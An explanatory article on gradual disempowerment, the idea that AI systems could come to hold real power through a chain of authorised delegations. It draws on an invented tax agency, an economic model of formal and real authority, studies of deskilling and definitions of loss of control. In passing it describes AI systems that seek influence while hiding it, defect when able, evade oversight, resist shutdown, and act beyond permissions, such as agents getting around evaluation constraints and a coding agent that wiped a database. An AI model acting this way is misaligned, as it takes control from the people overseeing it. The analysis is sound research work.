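# How AI systems could come to hold power through authorised delegation, without any act of rebellion

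## Power handed over step by step: the idea and where it came from

Authorised delegation of power to artificial intelligence (AI) is the transfer of tasks and decisions from people to AI systems, approved by someone with the right to do so. A bank does this on a small scale when it lets software decide minor loan applications. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, think that a long series of such transfers could leave AI systems deciding most of what matters in business, government and the armed forces. Every transfer would be authorised, no system would have to disobey anyone, and people might be unable to identify a moment when AI took over.

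An AI system's principal is the person or body that it acts for and that can give it authority. Lawyers and economists use the word in the same way for people. When someone sells a house through an estate agent, for example, the seller is the principal. Sanctioned delegation is the transfer of tasks or decisions to an AI system with the approval of someone entitled to give it. That approval may be a minister's order or a manager's click in a settings menu.

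Writers often switch between a narrow and a wide meaning of "aligned AI". In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its principals intend, and in the wide sense, if it reliably pursues what is good for them. A system that helps a man place bets all night because he asked it to is aligned in the narrow sense but hardly in the wide one.

An AI system defects when it knowingly acts against its principals, or outside its permissions, to gain or keep power. For example, it might copy itself to a server beyond its operators' reach so that they cannot switch it off. A system that miscalculates a refund has not defected, because it did not do so knowingly or to gain power.

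### Seizing power and receiving it

In the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, an AI system turns against humans. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a short version in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, and that a system far beyond it would very likely pursue goals of its own, and very likely the wrong ones. With anything like present methods, they expect the result to be human extinction. In such accounts, the system may behave well for a while, then act abruptly once it can win. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observed that this picture and the fear of deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work on extreme AI risk, including methods for keeping AI systems honest and tests for dangerous capabilities.

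On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described how people could give power to AI systems gradually, after talking to people involved in a forecast of fast but continuous AI progress. Alexander wrote that there "doesn't have to be any moment the AIs 'go rogue'". People hand over more and more control of civilisation and then have to see what the AI systems do with it. Alexander compared this with native rulers who invited European powers into their disputes. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military aid, and the other side would then make a deal with the French to keep up. After enough such bargains, Europeans owned the whole country, although everyone had seen it coming. The comparison is only partly apt, since the Europeans also used their armies, but it does show how rulers can lose much of their power through a series of invitations.

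An AI system could gain power both ways, because one that people have already put in charge of a great deal is better placed to seize the rest. A seizure involves an act that investigators could in principle test for, deter or catch. There is no such act when people hand power over, which is why RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, focuses on how people would notice that they were losing their agency as they off-loaded decisions to machines.

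### An invented example: the tax agency

A fictional national tax agency has several million returns to assess each year and a growing backlog. It brings in an AI system, whose role grows in four steps.

1. **Drafting.** The system reads each return and drafts a decision with reasons. An officer reads every draft, then signs it or changes it. The head of assessments approves the arrangement after a trial in which the drafts contain fewer errors than the officers' own work.
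2. **Deciding.** Officers turn out to sign nearly all the drafts unchanged. The agency's director therefore lets the system decide routine cases alone, while officers check a random sample of two in every hundred and hear all appeals.
3. **Designing the audit rules.** By now the system has processed far more returns than any officer has. The agency's board asks it to design the rules that pick out returns for closer inspection, and also the rules that pick which of its own decisions go into the sample. The board votes the rules through each year.
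4. **Advising on budget and staff.** The finance ministry asks the system for a forecast before it sets the agency's budget. The forecast favours fewer assessors and more computing capacity. The figures are sound, and the minister agrees.

Nobody has broken a rule. The system has stayed within its permissions and answered honestly, and each official had the right to approve what they approved and a decent reason for doing so. The director, the board and the minister still have every power they had at the start. But the system's work now determines who pays what, who is audited, which of the system's decisions people check, and how many people the agency employs to check them.

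One agency in this position is an administrative problem, and a parliament could probably undo it at some expense. The larger worry is that the same thing could happen in many institutions over the same years, including the courts, ministries, newspapers and firms that would otherwise notice and resist.

### How the idea developed

The idea is older than the texts that people now cite for it. In 2016 Alexander coined the phrase "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values. The best-known early statement is *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. He also remarked that none of the concerns in the essay was new.

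Christiano began with the claim that machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods, and much less good at reaching the goals behind them. For example, reported crime is easier to count than actual crime. In the tax agency, such a system would close cases quickly and provoke few appeals, but it might not tax people fairly. As these systems take over more of the work, human reasoning has less effect on where society goes. The essay added the idea that a catastrophe might contain no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and that leaders might keep their nominal authority after losing control of the institutions beneath them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. People could not reverse the change, partly because they would have no other way to get the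 work done and partly because the collective system could stop them.

Defection still had a large part in Christiano's 2019 essay, whose second half describes systems that seek influence and eventually turn on the institutions they serve. He also presented the whole account as what happens if researchers fail at alignment in the narrow sense. Later writers relied less on both defection and alignment failure.

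In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) told a story in which competitive pressure leads companies to automate their management, until mostly automated firms trade chiefly with one another and people can no longer stop them. The ending is the same in two variants, one in which engineers are replaced before managers and another in which banks adapt instead of falling behind. The essay contributed the idea that no single person or AI system need cause this outcome, so aligning or shutting down one system or company may not prevent it.

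The paper by Kulveit and five co-authors followed in January 2025, and a version appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It named the process gradual disempowerment, the term most people now use for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They reasoned that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run them.

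Within six years, the argument had gone from a story about what happens when alignment fails to a claim that aligning individual systems would not be enough. The later claim is bolder and, if true, more troubling, because alignment is the main remedy the field has been working on. But all three works rely on reasoning about incentives and scenarios, and none measures how far the process has gone. Christiano conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely to come true as described. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the risk seriously but reports great uncertainty about how likely the scenarios are. One objection it lists is that, if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced AI systems will help them deal with this one.

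### Three cases

The tax-agency story leaves open what the AI system would do if it stood to gain by disobeying. The four steps could happen in the same way with different answers to that question, but it matters a good deal which answer is true.

The system may do what the agency asks and have no disposition to defect, even if given the chance. 80,000 Hours explains that people could lose control even to AI systems that follow human directions. In its illustration, a company's board tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price falls because the AI systems had the better strategy. An obedient system will hand power back when told to, but someone has to give the order, know enough to give a sensible one, and have people ready to do the work afterwards. These obstacles lie in the institution, so an examination of the AI system would find nothing wrong with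 it. Not everyone regards this case as a failure. Alexander's version, in which people no longer understand how their AI systems keep the world safe but still feel in control, is titled "The Good Ending".

Alternatively, the system would defect if necessary, but it never becomes necessary. Christiano explained how training could produce such a system. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has a strong reason to perform well because that gains it more influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It could be common because influence is useful for many different goals, while developers intend only a narrow range of goals. But training changes systems gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

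Such a system might at some point have a decisive defection opportunity, a situation in which it would succeed if it defected, alone or with other systems. In the main version of Christiano's story, the systems take that opportunity, but he also allowed for "bloodless revolutions" in which they operate legally throughout. Alexander similarly imagined AI systems that are only mostly aligned, control most of the economy, and pursue their own ends within the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave roughly a 5% chance that such an arrangement would turn out well for humans. In the tax agency, a system that secretly wanted more computing capacity would give its honest forecast and receive the capacity. Knowingly slanting the forecast to get more would already be defection. As long as honest work brings the system what it wants, its record looks the same as that of a system with no such wish.

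In the remaining case, there are many AI systems and they share no aim. Taxpayers have AI systems that prepare their returns, banks have others that report income, and the agency has its own. Each serves its own principal and adjusts to the others, and their interactions determine how much tax people actually pay, without anyone having decided it. Critch's automated companies are the same case at the scale of an economy. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) draws a parallel with a recent incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, found a way to exchange messages during security evaluations at OpenAI and built on one another's discoveries. The incident supports the narrower point that a group of AI systems can behave in ways no one would predict from examining a single member. But it is a poor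 example of authorised delegation, because the agents got around constraints their designers had meant them to respect.

Writers disagree about whether having many AI systems makes people safer. Critch thought that competition among the systems could displace people, whatever each system's goals were. Alexander thought that people might have more room to bargain if the system running missile defence had different values from the one running factories, though Kokotajlo doubted that promoting such variety would help much.

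### Public attention in autumn 2026

The subject reached general news after public alarm about AI in September. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced that alarm largely to the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI developer Anthropic and to warnings from two of the company's senior figures. On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a broad audience. A day later, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported Kulveit's point that gradual disempowerment requires no deliberate scheme by AI systems. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, people in the field were also arguing heatedly by early December about handover, a deliberate and lasting transfer of control over society's direction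 to AI systems.

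## The right to decide, the power to decide, and the cost of taking power back

The director of the invented tax agency never gave up the right to overrule the AI system, yet by the end the system's work determined most of what the agency did. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of their examples, a large company, shareholders have rights over the board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

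### How real authority moves

Aghion and Tirole explained the gap between the right to decide and the power to decide by differences in knowledge. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, a reversal will probably make matters worse, so a boss who has not studied the question approves the decision.

In their model, a principal and an agent have to choose one project from several that look identical until someone investigates. Some of the projects are so bad that it is better to do nothing than to pick blindly. The model needs five quantities:

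- **E** is the probability that the principal learns which option is best for her.
- **e** is the probability that the agent learns what the options are worth.
- **B** is the principal's payoff from her best option.
- **a** is the share of B that she gets, on average, from the option the agent prefers. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the agent's choice is always as good for her as her own.
- **c** measures how hard it is for the principal to investigate.

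If the principal learns the answer, she picks her own best option and the agent's opinion makes no difference. If only the agent learns it, she approves the agent's choice, because a share of B is better than nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If neither learns anything, nothing happens.

The principal decides how much effort to put into E. If she doesn't investigate, the agent is informed with probability e and its choice then gives her aB, so she can expect eaB. If her investigation succeeds, she gets B instead, so a small increase in E is worth (1 − ea)B per unit. Aghion and Tirole left the exact cost of investigating open. A simple choice is cE²/2, which means a small increase in E costs cE per unit. She raises E until the cost of a further increase equals the gain, at cE = (1 − ea)B. If B and c are both 1, this becomes E = 1 − ea.

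The table applies the formula to three agents. The last column gives the principal's expected payoff after subtracting the cost of her effort.

| a | e | Principal decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Principal's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10.9% | 88.2% | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 50.5% | 49.0% | 0.5% | 0.62 |

When an agent with a = 0.9 becomes much better informed, its real authority rises from about 22% to 88%. An equally well-informed agent whose choices give the principal only half of her best payoff has about 49%, because the principal finds it worthwhile to investigate much more. So the more trustworthy the agent is, in both competence and aims, the more fully power passes to it. The principal has the same right to overrule the agent in all three rows. She also has no reason to regret the change from the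 first row to the second, since it raises her payoff by half. Anyone in an institution who opposed such a shift would therefore have to argue against a real improvement.

Distrusting an agent protects the principal only if she has time to investigate the options. Aghion and Tirole extended the model to a principal with several identical agents who compete for her limited attention. With the cost formula used here, E is then divided by the number of agents. A principal with ten agents like the one in the third row would learn the best option for herself only about 5% of the time, and each agent would have real authority in 94% of its decisions. An official in charge of AI systems could easily have more than ten.

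Deadlines have a similar effect. In another extension, investigation delays a product that will soon be obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops investigating, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves its proposal without checking it.

### What the model leaves out

Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, and their agent chooses how hard to work. Close supervision discourages effort, because the agent has little reason to investigate if the principal will probably decide anyway. The figures above hold e fixed, which is reasonable for an AI system whose competence depends mainly on its developers. The shift would tend to be larger with a human agent, because an agent that expects less interference works harder, and the principal then checks even less.

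A more serious omission is the principal's uncertainty about a. People who use an AI system have to estimate a, and they could estimate it too high for a system like the one in section 1, which behaves well only because good behaviour gets it what it wants. Suppose e is 0.99 and the principal believes a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. She will investigate as little as in the second row, and her payoff will be about 0.54 instead of the 0.90 she expects. If she had known the true value of a, she would have investigated more and received 0.62.

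Even this mistaken principal does slightly better than the 0.50 she would get with no agent. That result depends on the basic model's assumption that the agent's preferred option is never worse for her, on average, than doing nothing. The assumption is sensible for a division manager who favours a pet project, but it excludes the disasters that people worry about with advanced AI.

The basic model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out the possibility that a principal who seldom investigates gets out of practice, which would raise c. If c doubled, the principal in the second row would learn the best option about 5% of the time instead of 11%.

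In the basic model, the principal also loses nothing by overruling the agent. Aghion and Tirole sketched a variant, called contingent delegation, in which the agent can act without prior approval and the principal can stop it afterwards only at a heavy loss. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and the takeover of a company. The principal intervenes only if it would lose more by leaving things alone. The tax agency reached this position at its second step, when the director let the system decide routine cases alone. A sensible director will tolerate larger errors when stepping in would mean a larger loss.

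### The British Crown

Under the British monarchy, formal and real authority have long been held by different people. In law, the monarch still appoints the prime minister and must assent to a bill before it becomes an Act of Parliament. In practice, ministers decide and the monarch follows their advice. The last monarch to refuse assent to a bill was Queen Anne in 1708, and she did so on her ministers' advice.

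George I largely stopped attending cabinet meetings after 1717, so ministers settled business among themselves and brought him the result. No single statute gave them these decisions. They knew more about the business than he did, and they could get taxes and laws through the House of Commons, which no king could do alone.

William IV still had the right to dismiss his ministers, and in November 1834 he used it to remove Lord Melbourne's government. The ministers left office as he told them to, and Robert Peel formed a new government and called an election. Peel failed to win a majority in the Commons and resigned the following April. William had to take Melbourne back because he had nobody else who could do the work. No British monarch has dismissed a government since.

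The comparison with AI has limits. A civil war and the revolution of 1688 had already weakened the Crown, so delegation does not explain the whole change. Power also passed to people whom Parliament, and later a broad electorate, could remove, which is why few people now regret it. The case is evidence that a formal right can survive for centuries with little real authority behind it. Whether such a transfer is harmful depends on who receives the power and who can hold them to account.

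### What it takes to withdraw a delegation

Revocability describes whether the principal could in practice take back a delegated function, and at what cost. It depends on five things: the legal right to withdraw the function, the technical means to do so, people who still have the skills to perform it, a working substitute, and the ability to notice that withdrawal is needed.

The tax agency's director has the legal right to stop the system from deciding routine cases, since whoever allows this can usually forbid it again. Later commitments could restrict that right. For example, the agency might sign a ten-year contract with the supplier, or parliament might promise every taxpayer a decision within a day, which only the system could deliver.

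Switching the system off is technically simple if it runs on the agency's own computers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accepted that an off switch is a practical safeguard in many settings, but pointed out that it becomes less effective when several copies of a system run in different organisations, or when other people and systems have already acted on its output. If banks have used the agency's assessments to grant or refuse loans, switching off the system will not reverse those decisions.

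An agency can preserve the skill to do a task without having a substitute for the AI system that does it. Ten excellent assessors would preserve the skill of assessing tax returns without help, but they could not run a tax agency. A substitute would require enough assessors, with the offices, procedures and older software they need, to assess several million returns a year.

The agency might use a second AI system as the substitute, which would free it from a faulty system or an expensive supplier but leave the function with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki added that a fallback has to be independent of the failure that makes it necessary. A second system built on the same underlying model might well make the same mistakes.

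Finally, someone has to notice that something is wrong. This is the agency's weakest point, because the system itself designed the rules for which of its decisions officers check. Sienicki and Sienicki described intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. They allowed for shortcuts, such as automatic limits that stop a system before anyone understands the fault, but someone has to set those limits in advance.

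Strength in one part does little to make up for the absence of another. Sienicki and Sienicki observed that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. William IV was in much the same position. Sienicki and Sienicki's list of factors overlaps heavily with these five, and they did not try to quantify it. They also thought organisations can avoid this kind of dependence if they keep human expertise, maintain independent fallbacks and rehearse the change-over.

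### Whether people lose the skill

Researchers have studied human skill more directly than the other four parts, with mixed results. The best-known study of working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

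In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on the doctors had its help on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

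The study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall, though a fall of that size within months would be alarming if it had. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the mix of patients may have changed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back by themselves.

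Other results in the same study are ambiguous. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it was introduced. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

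One such trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

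Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the start and the end. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

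Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. This would be good news for revocability, because the Norwegian trial is closer to what happens after a withdrawal. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes another reassuring result, from a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. But the study was not randomised, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

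Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of harm, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the second, participants solved fraction problems either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

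How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the fractions experiment, those who reported asking it mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the effect would fade by the next morning or build up over years of use.

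People who use AI while learning a job may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. The developers with AI were not significantly faster on average. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who supervise an AI programmer need to find its errors.

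Some doctors don't see every such change as a loss. In a letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who no longer need to search every frame for polyps can attend to other parts of the examination. They called this skill reallocation and thought it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their argument is fair for medicine, where doctors remain in the room and do the rest of the work, but it is less reassuring when an institution has delegated a whole function.

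There is good evidence that AI assistance can get in the way of learning, but only weak evidence that it makes experienced professionals forget what they know. An institution can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it. If the tax agency stops hiring assessors, it will lose the skill when the last of them retires. None of these studies tests for this kind of loss, which over ten or twenty years could matter more than any decline in individual ability.

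Managers may also find it hard to tell when people have lost skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles first alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who used AI solved 0.22 more puzzle items a minute with it than they did alone afterwards. The difference is small, but anyone who judged their unaided ability by their assisted work would have overestimated it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods of work with the AI turned off. These periods would help preserve skill and show how much of it was left.

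### How withdrawal can stop being worthwhile

Suppose that the tax agency's delegation was a mistake and costs the public 2 units a year. Whoever considers ending it looks ten years ahead, so withdrawal always saves 20 units. Withdrawal costs 5 units at first, mostly for hiring and training, but that cost grows by 30% a year as assessors retire and other institutions build their own systems around the agency's.

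At the start, the agency would gain 15 units by withdrawing. After three years, withdrawal costs about 11 units and is still clearly worthwhile. After five years it costs 18.6, leaving almost no gain. The cost passes the 20-unit benefit during the sixth year and reaches 24.1 by the end of it. From then on, a director who compares the cost and benefit honestly will keep an arrangement that everyone agrees is bad. The delegation is no worse than it was at the start, and the director still has the right to end it.

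The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the cost of withdrawal grew by only 10% a year, it would not pass 20 until the fifteenth year. If instead the arrangement were due to end after ten years, withdrawal would save less the later it happened, and would stop being worthwhile in the fourth year.

The agency could also pay to keep the cost of withdrawal down. Suppose that for 0.5 units a year it could employ a small team to keep assessing returns by hand and to train others if necessary, and that this would hold the cost of withdrawal at 5 units. Over six years the team would cost 3 units. If the agency then discovered that the delegation was bad, it could still withdraw and gain 15 units. Ignoring interest, the team is worth its cost if the chance of a bad delegation is more than one in five.

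A director whose AI system has done well in every trial may reasonably think the chance is lower than that and cut the team. The agency is then least prepared to do without the system that has earned the most trust and so, in Aghion and Tirole's model, holds the most real authority.

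## When authorised delegation counts as loss of control

By the end of the sixth year, the tax agency's director would keep a bad arrangement because ending it would cost more than it would save. Some people would say that the agency had lost control of its AI system, others that it had made a poor bargain. The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Aviation authorities use it when an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. Most writers on AI use it to mean that a system escapes or resists the people in charge of it, which poorly describes a system that received all its powers by permission.

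### Definitions in reports and laws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control scenarios as those in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". This definition does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. It also covers cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The previous edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left it unclear whether such cases counted, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out.

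The discussion that follows the definition is narrower. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, they have a "harmful propensity" to use them, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. An obedient system lacks the propensity. In a footnote, they limit the discussion to "active" loss of control, as opposed to the "passive" kind, in which widespread adoption undermines human control "through over-reliance on AI for decision-making". They therefore accept that authorised delegation can lead people to lose control, but most of their evidence concerns other questions, such as whether AI systems can evade oversight. People can rely too much on a system that does not evade oversight.

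The word "anyone's" also excludes an AI system that runs a country under the firm control of one general or one company. Someone still controls that system, even if everyone else has become powerless.

Lawmakers' definitions vary in the same way. Stix and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This describes what people can do, so it could cover a case in which they approved every step. By contrast, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal mostly lists things an AI system might do, such as disobeying its instructions, changing its safety constraints without authorisation or subverting attempts to shut it down. A system that stayed within its permissions would do almost none of these things.

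### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried to define loss of control more precisely by examining the scenarios people describe. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

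Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations from bounded and strict loss of control. A deviation is easy to stop and does limited harm, up to about $1.4 billion of damage, a limit they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. In one of their examples, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database although it had been told to change nothing. They do not count deviations as loss of control proper. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent". Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the other four, which all end in human extinction, are strict.

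A peaceful, permanent transfer of power to AI systems is hard to place on this scale. Stix and colleagues' summary describes the strict degree as events that result in "humanity as a whole becoming extinct", which would exclude such a transfer. Elsewhere they give extinction only as an example and set the threshold at existential catastrophe, the point at which "humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense". A permanent transfer might be the clearest case of that loss.

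Their method could not have settled the matter. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so a scenario could not score high on one and low on the other. Yet a peaceful transfer of power might be impossible to reverse even while the economy grew every year. They also considered only negative outcomes and left human disempowerment out of their study because of "its uncertain nature".

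Their account of how loss of control comes about does include authorised delegation. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has enough capability, access and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it, or could acquire them by itself. AI systems might create this state by getting round their restrictions. On the human-led path, people create it by deploying an advanced system somewhere critical, such as defence, and giving it wide permissions because they misjudge it, accept more risk in return for more usefulness, or feel they have to keep up with competitors.

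Stix and colleagues compare living in this state to sitting on a powder keg, with a malfunction as the spark. The malfunction can be misalignment or an ordinary fault, and they call it a "necessary condition" for loss of control. By this definition, people could hand everything to a system that never malfunctioned, become unable to take any of it back, and still not have lost control. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a system would never malfunction, so this gap matters little for their purpose of preparing governments for emergencies. It matters more for authorised delegation, in which the system may work exactly as intended. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which it happened, which is hard to reconcile with a definition under which control is lost only once a malfunction occurs.

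### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most of these definitions take the meaning of "control" for granted. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, objected to this and defined control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to "reliably achieve those goals". The condition about foregone conclusions excludes outcomes that people want but do not influence, such as the sun rising every morning.

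On this account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working cycle of observing the situation, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans. The goals of anyone or anything they rely on must also fit their own well enough. The tax agency is weak on at least two of these. Its officers observe the system's work through a sample the system designed, and the agency has fewer assessors to step in.

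Chin and colleagues explicitly include authorised delegation in loss of control. At the scale of humanity, they write, it can be "the gradual, compounding accumulation of local (and often rational) delegations", which they identify with gradual disempowerment. They add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its own work, though nothing else has taken charge of the court.

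The drawback is that the definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose control when they miss a train, and governments when they lose an election. To make the concept usable, they insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level. Without the distinction between levels, every delegation would count as a loss of control. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, even though it does not decide when its drivers brake. If a driver steals the truck, the company loses control of the delivery, while the driver still controls the truck. Giving up control of details can even be the best way to keep control of the result, as when a manager lets skilled staff solve a problem their own way.

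### Four possible tests

Disobedience can cause a loss of control, but people can also lose control of an AI system that obeys them. The tax agency's system never disobeyed, yet its officials can no longer say with confidence whether it audits the right people. The system that wiped the database did disobey, but its owners could easily regain control. Checking for disobedience is still useful because it identifies cases that call for a quick response. It is also fairly easy, since investigators can compare what the system did with its instructions and permissions.

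Another test is whether people can still take the power back. This fits Bengio and colleagues' wording and explains what happened to the British Crown, whose ministers broke no rule. However, dependence on something is not enough to show that it is out of control. A modern city could not give up electricity without disaster, yet its residents still decide what to use it for. A successful recovery also does not show that people were in control all along. A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control of the truck, even if she regains it two seconds later.

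A third possible test is whether outcomes would change if people changed their minds. This comes closest to what Chin and colleagues mean by control, and it allows people to delegate a great deal as long as they get what they ask for. It requires more than a match between wishes and results, because the match could be a coincidence, as when people want the sun to rise and it does, or AI systems could have shaped the wishes. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes to the right, and the change persisted after they switched the feed off. If a system can move people's wishes towards what it was going to do anyway, they would report in a survey that they were satisfied.

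The last test is whether people still understand enough to have definite preferences. The tax agency's board approves the audit rules every year, but if its members cannot tell a good rule from a bad one, they have no real preference for the system to follow. The other tests miss this problem. If this test is applied too strictly, though, hardly anyone has ever been in control of anything. An airline passenger needs to know where she wants to go, but not how a jet engine works. People need to understand their aims and the main alternatives, and they can leave the methods to others.

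### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to five cases, some of which involve no AI. In each column, "yes" points towards a loss of control.

| Case | Did the agent disobey? | Is the power beyond recovery? | Do outcomes ignore people's wishes? | Do people understand too little to have definite wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency after its fourth step | No | No, but recovery is costly | In part | In part |
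| Aircraft autopilot in normal flight | No | No | No | No |
| Independent central bank | No | Depends on the law | On interest rates, by design | No |
| Patient who follows a doctor | No | No | No | About methods, not aims |
| Population that never wishes to take power back | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Whether the tax agency's delegation counts as loss of control depends on whose control is meant. The director has lost much of his control over audits, but Parliament still controls taxation. If Parliament raised the top rate of tax, the system would apply the new rate the next day.

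An autopilot holds a course that the pilots choose, and they can disconnect it in a moment. This is among the safest kinds of delegation, but even here the power to take over may not be enough. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft themselves. They did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Chin and colleagues cite the accident as a failure of sensing, and it is also a case in which people regained full authority but could not use it.

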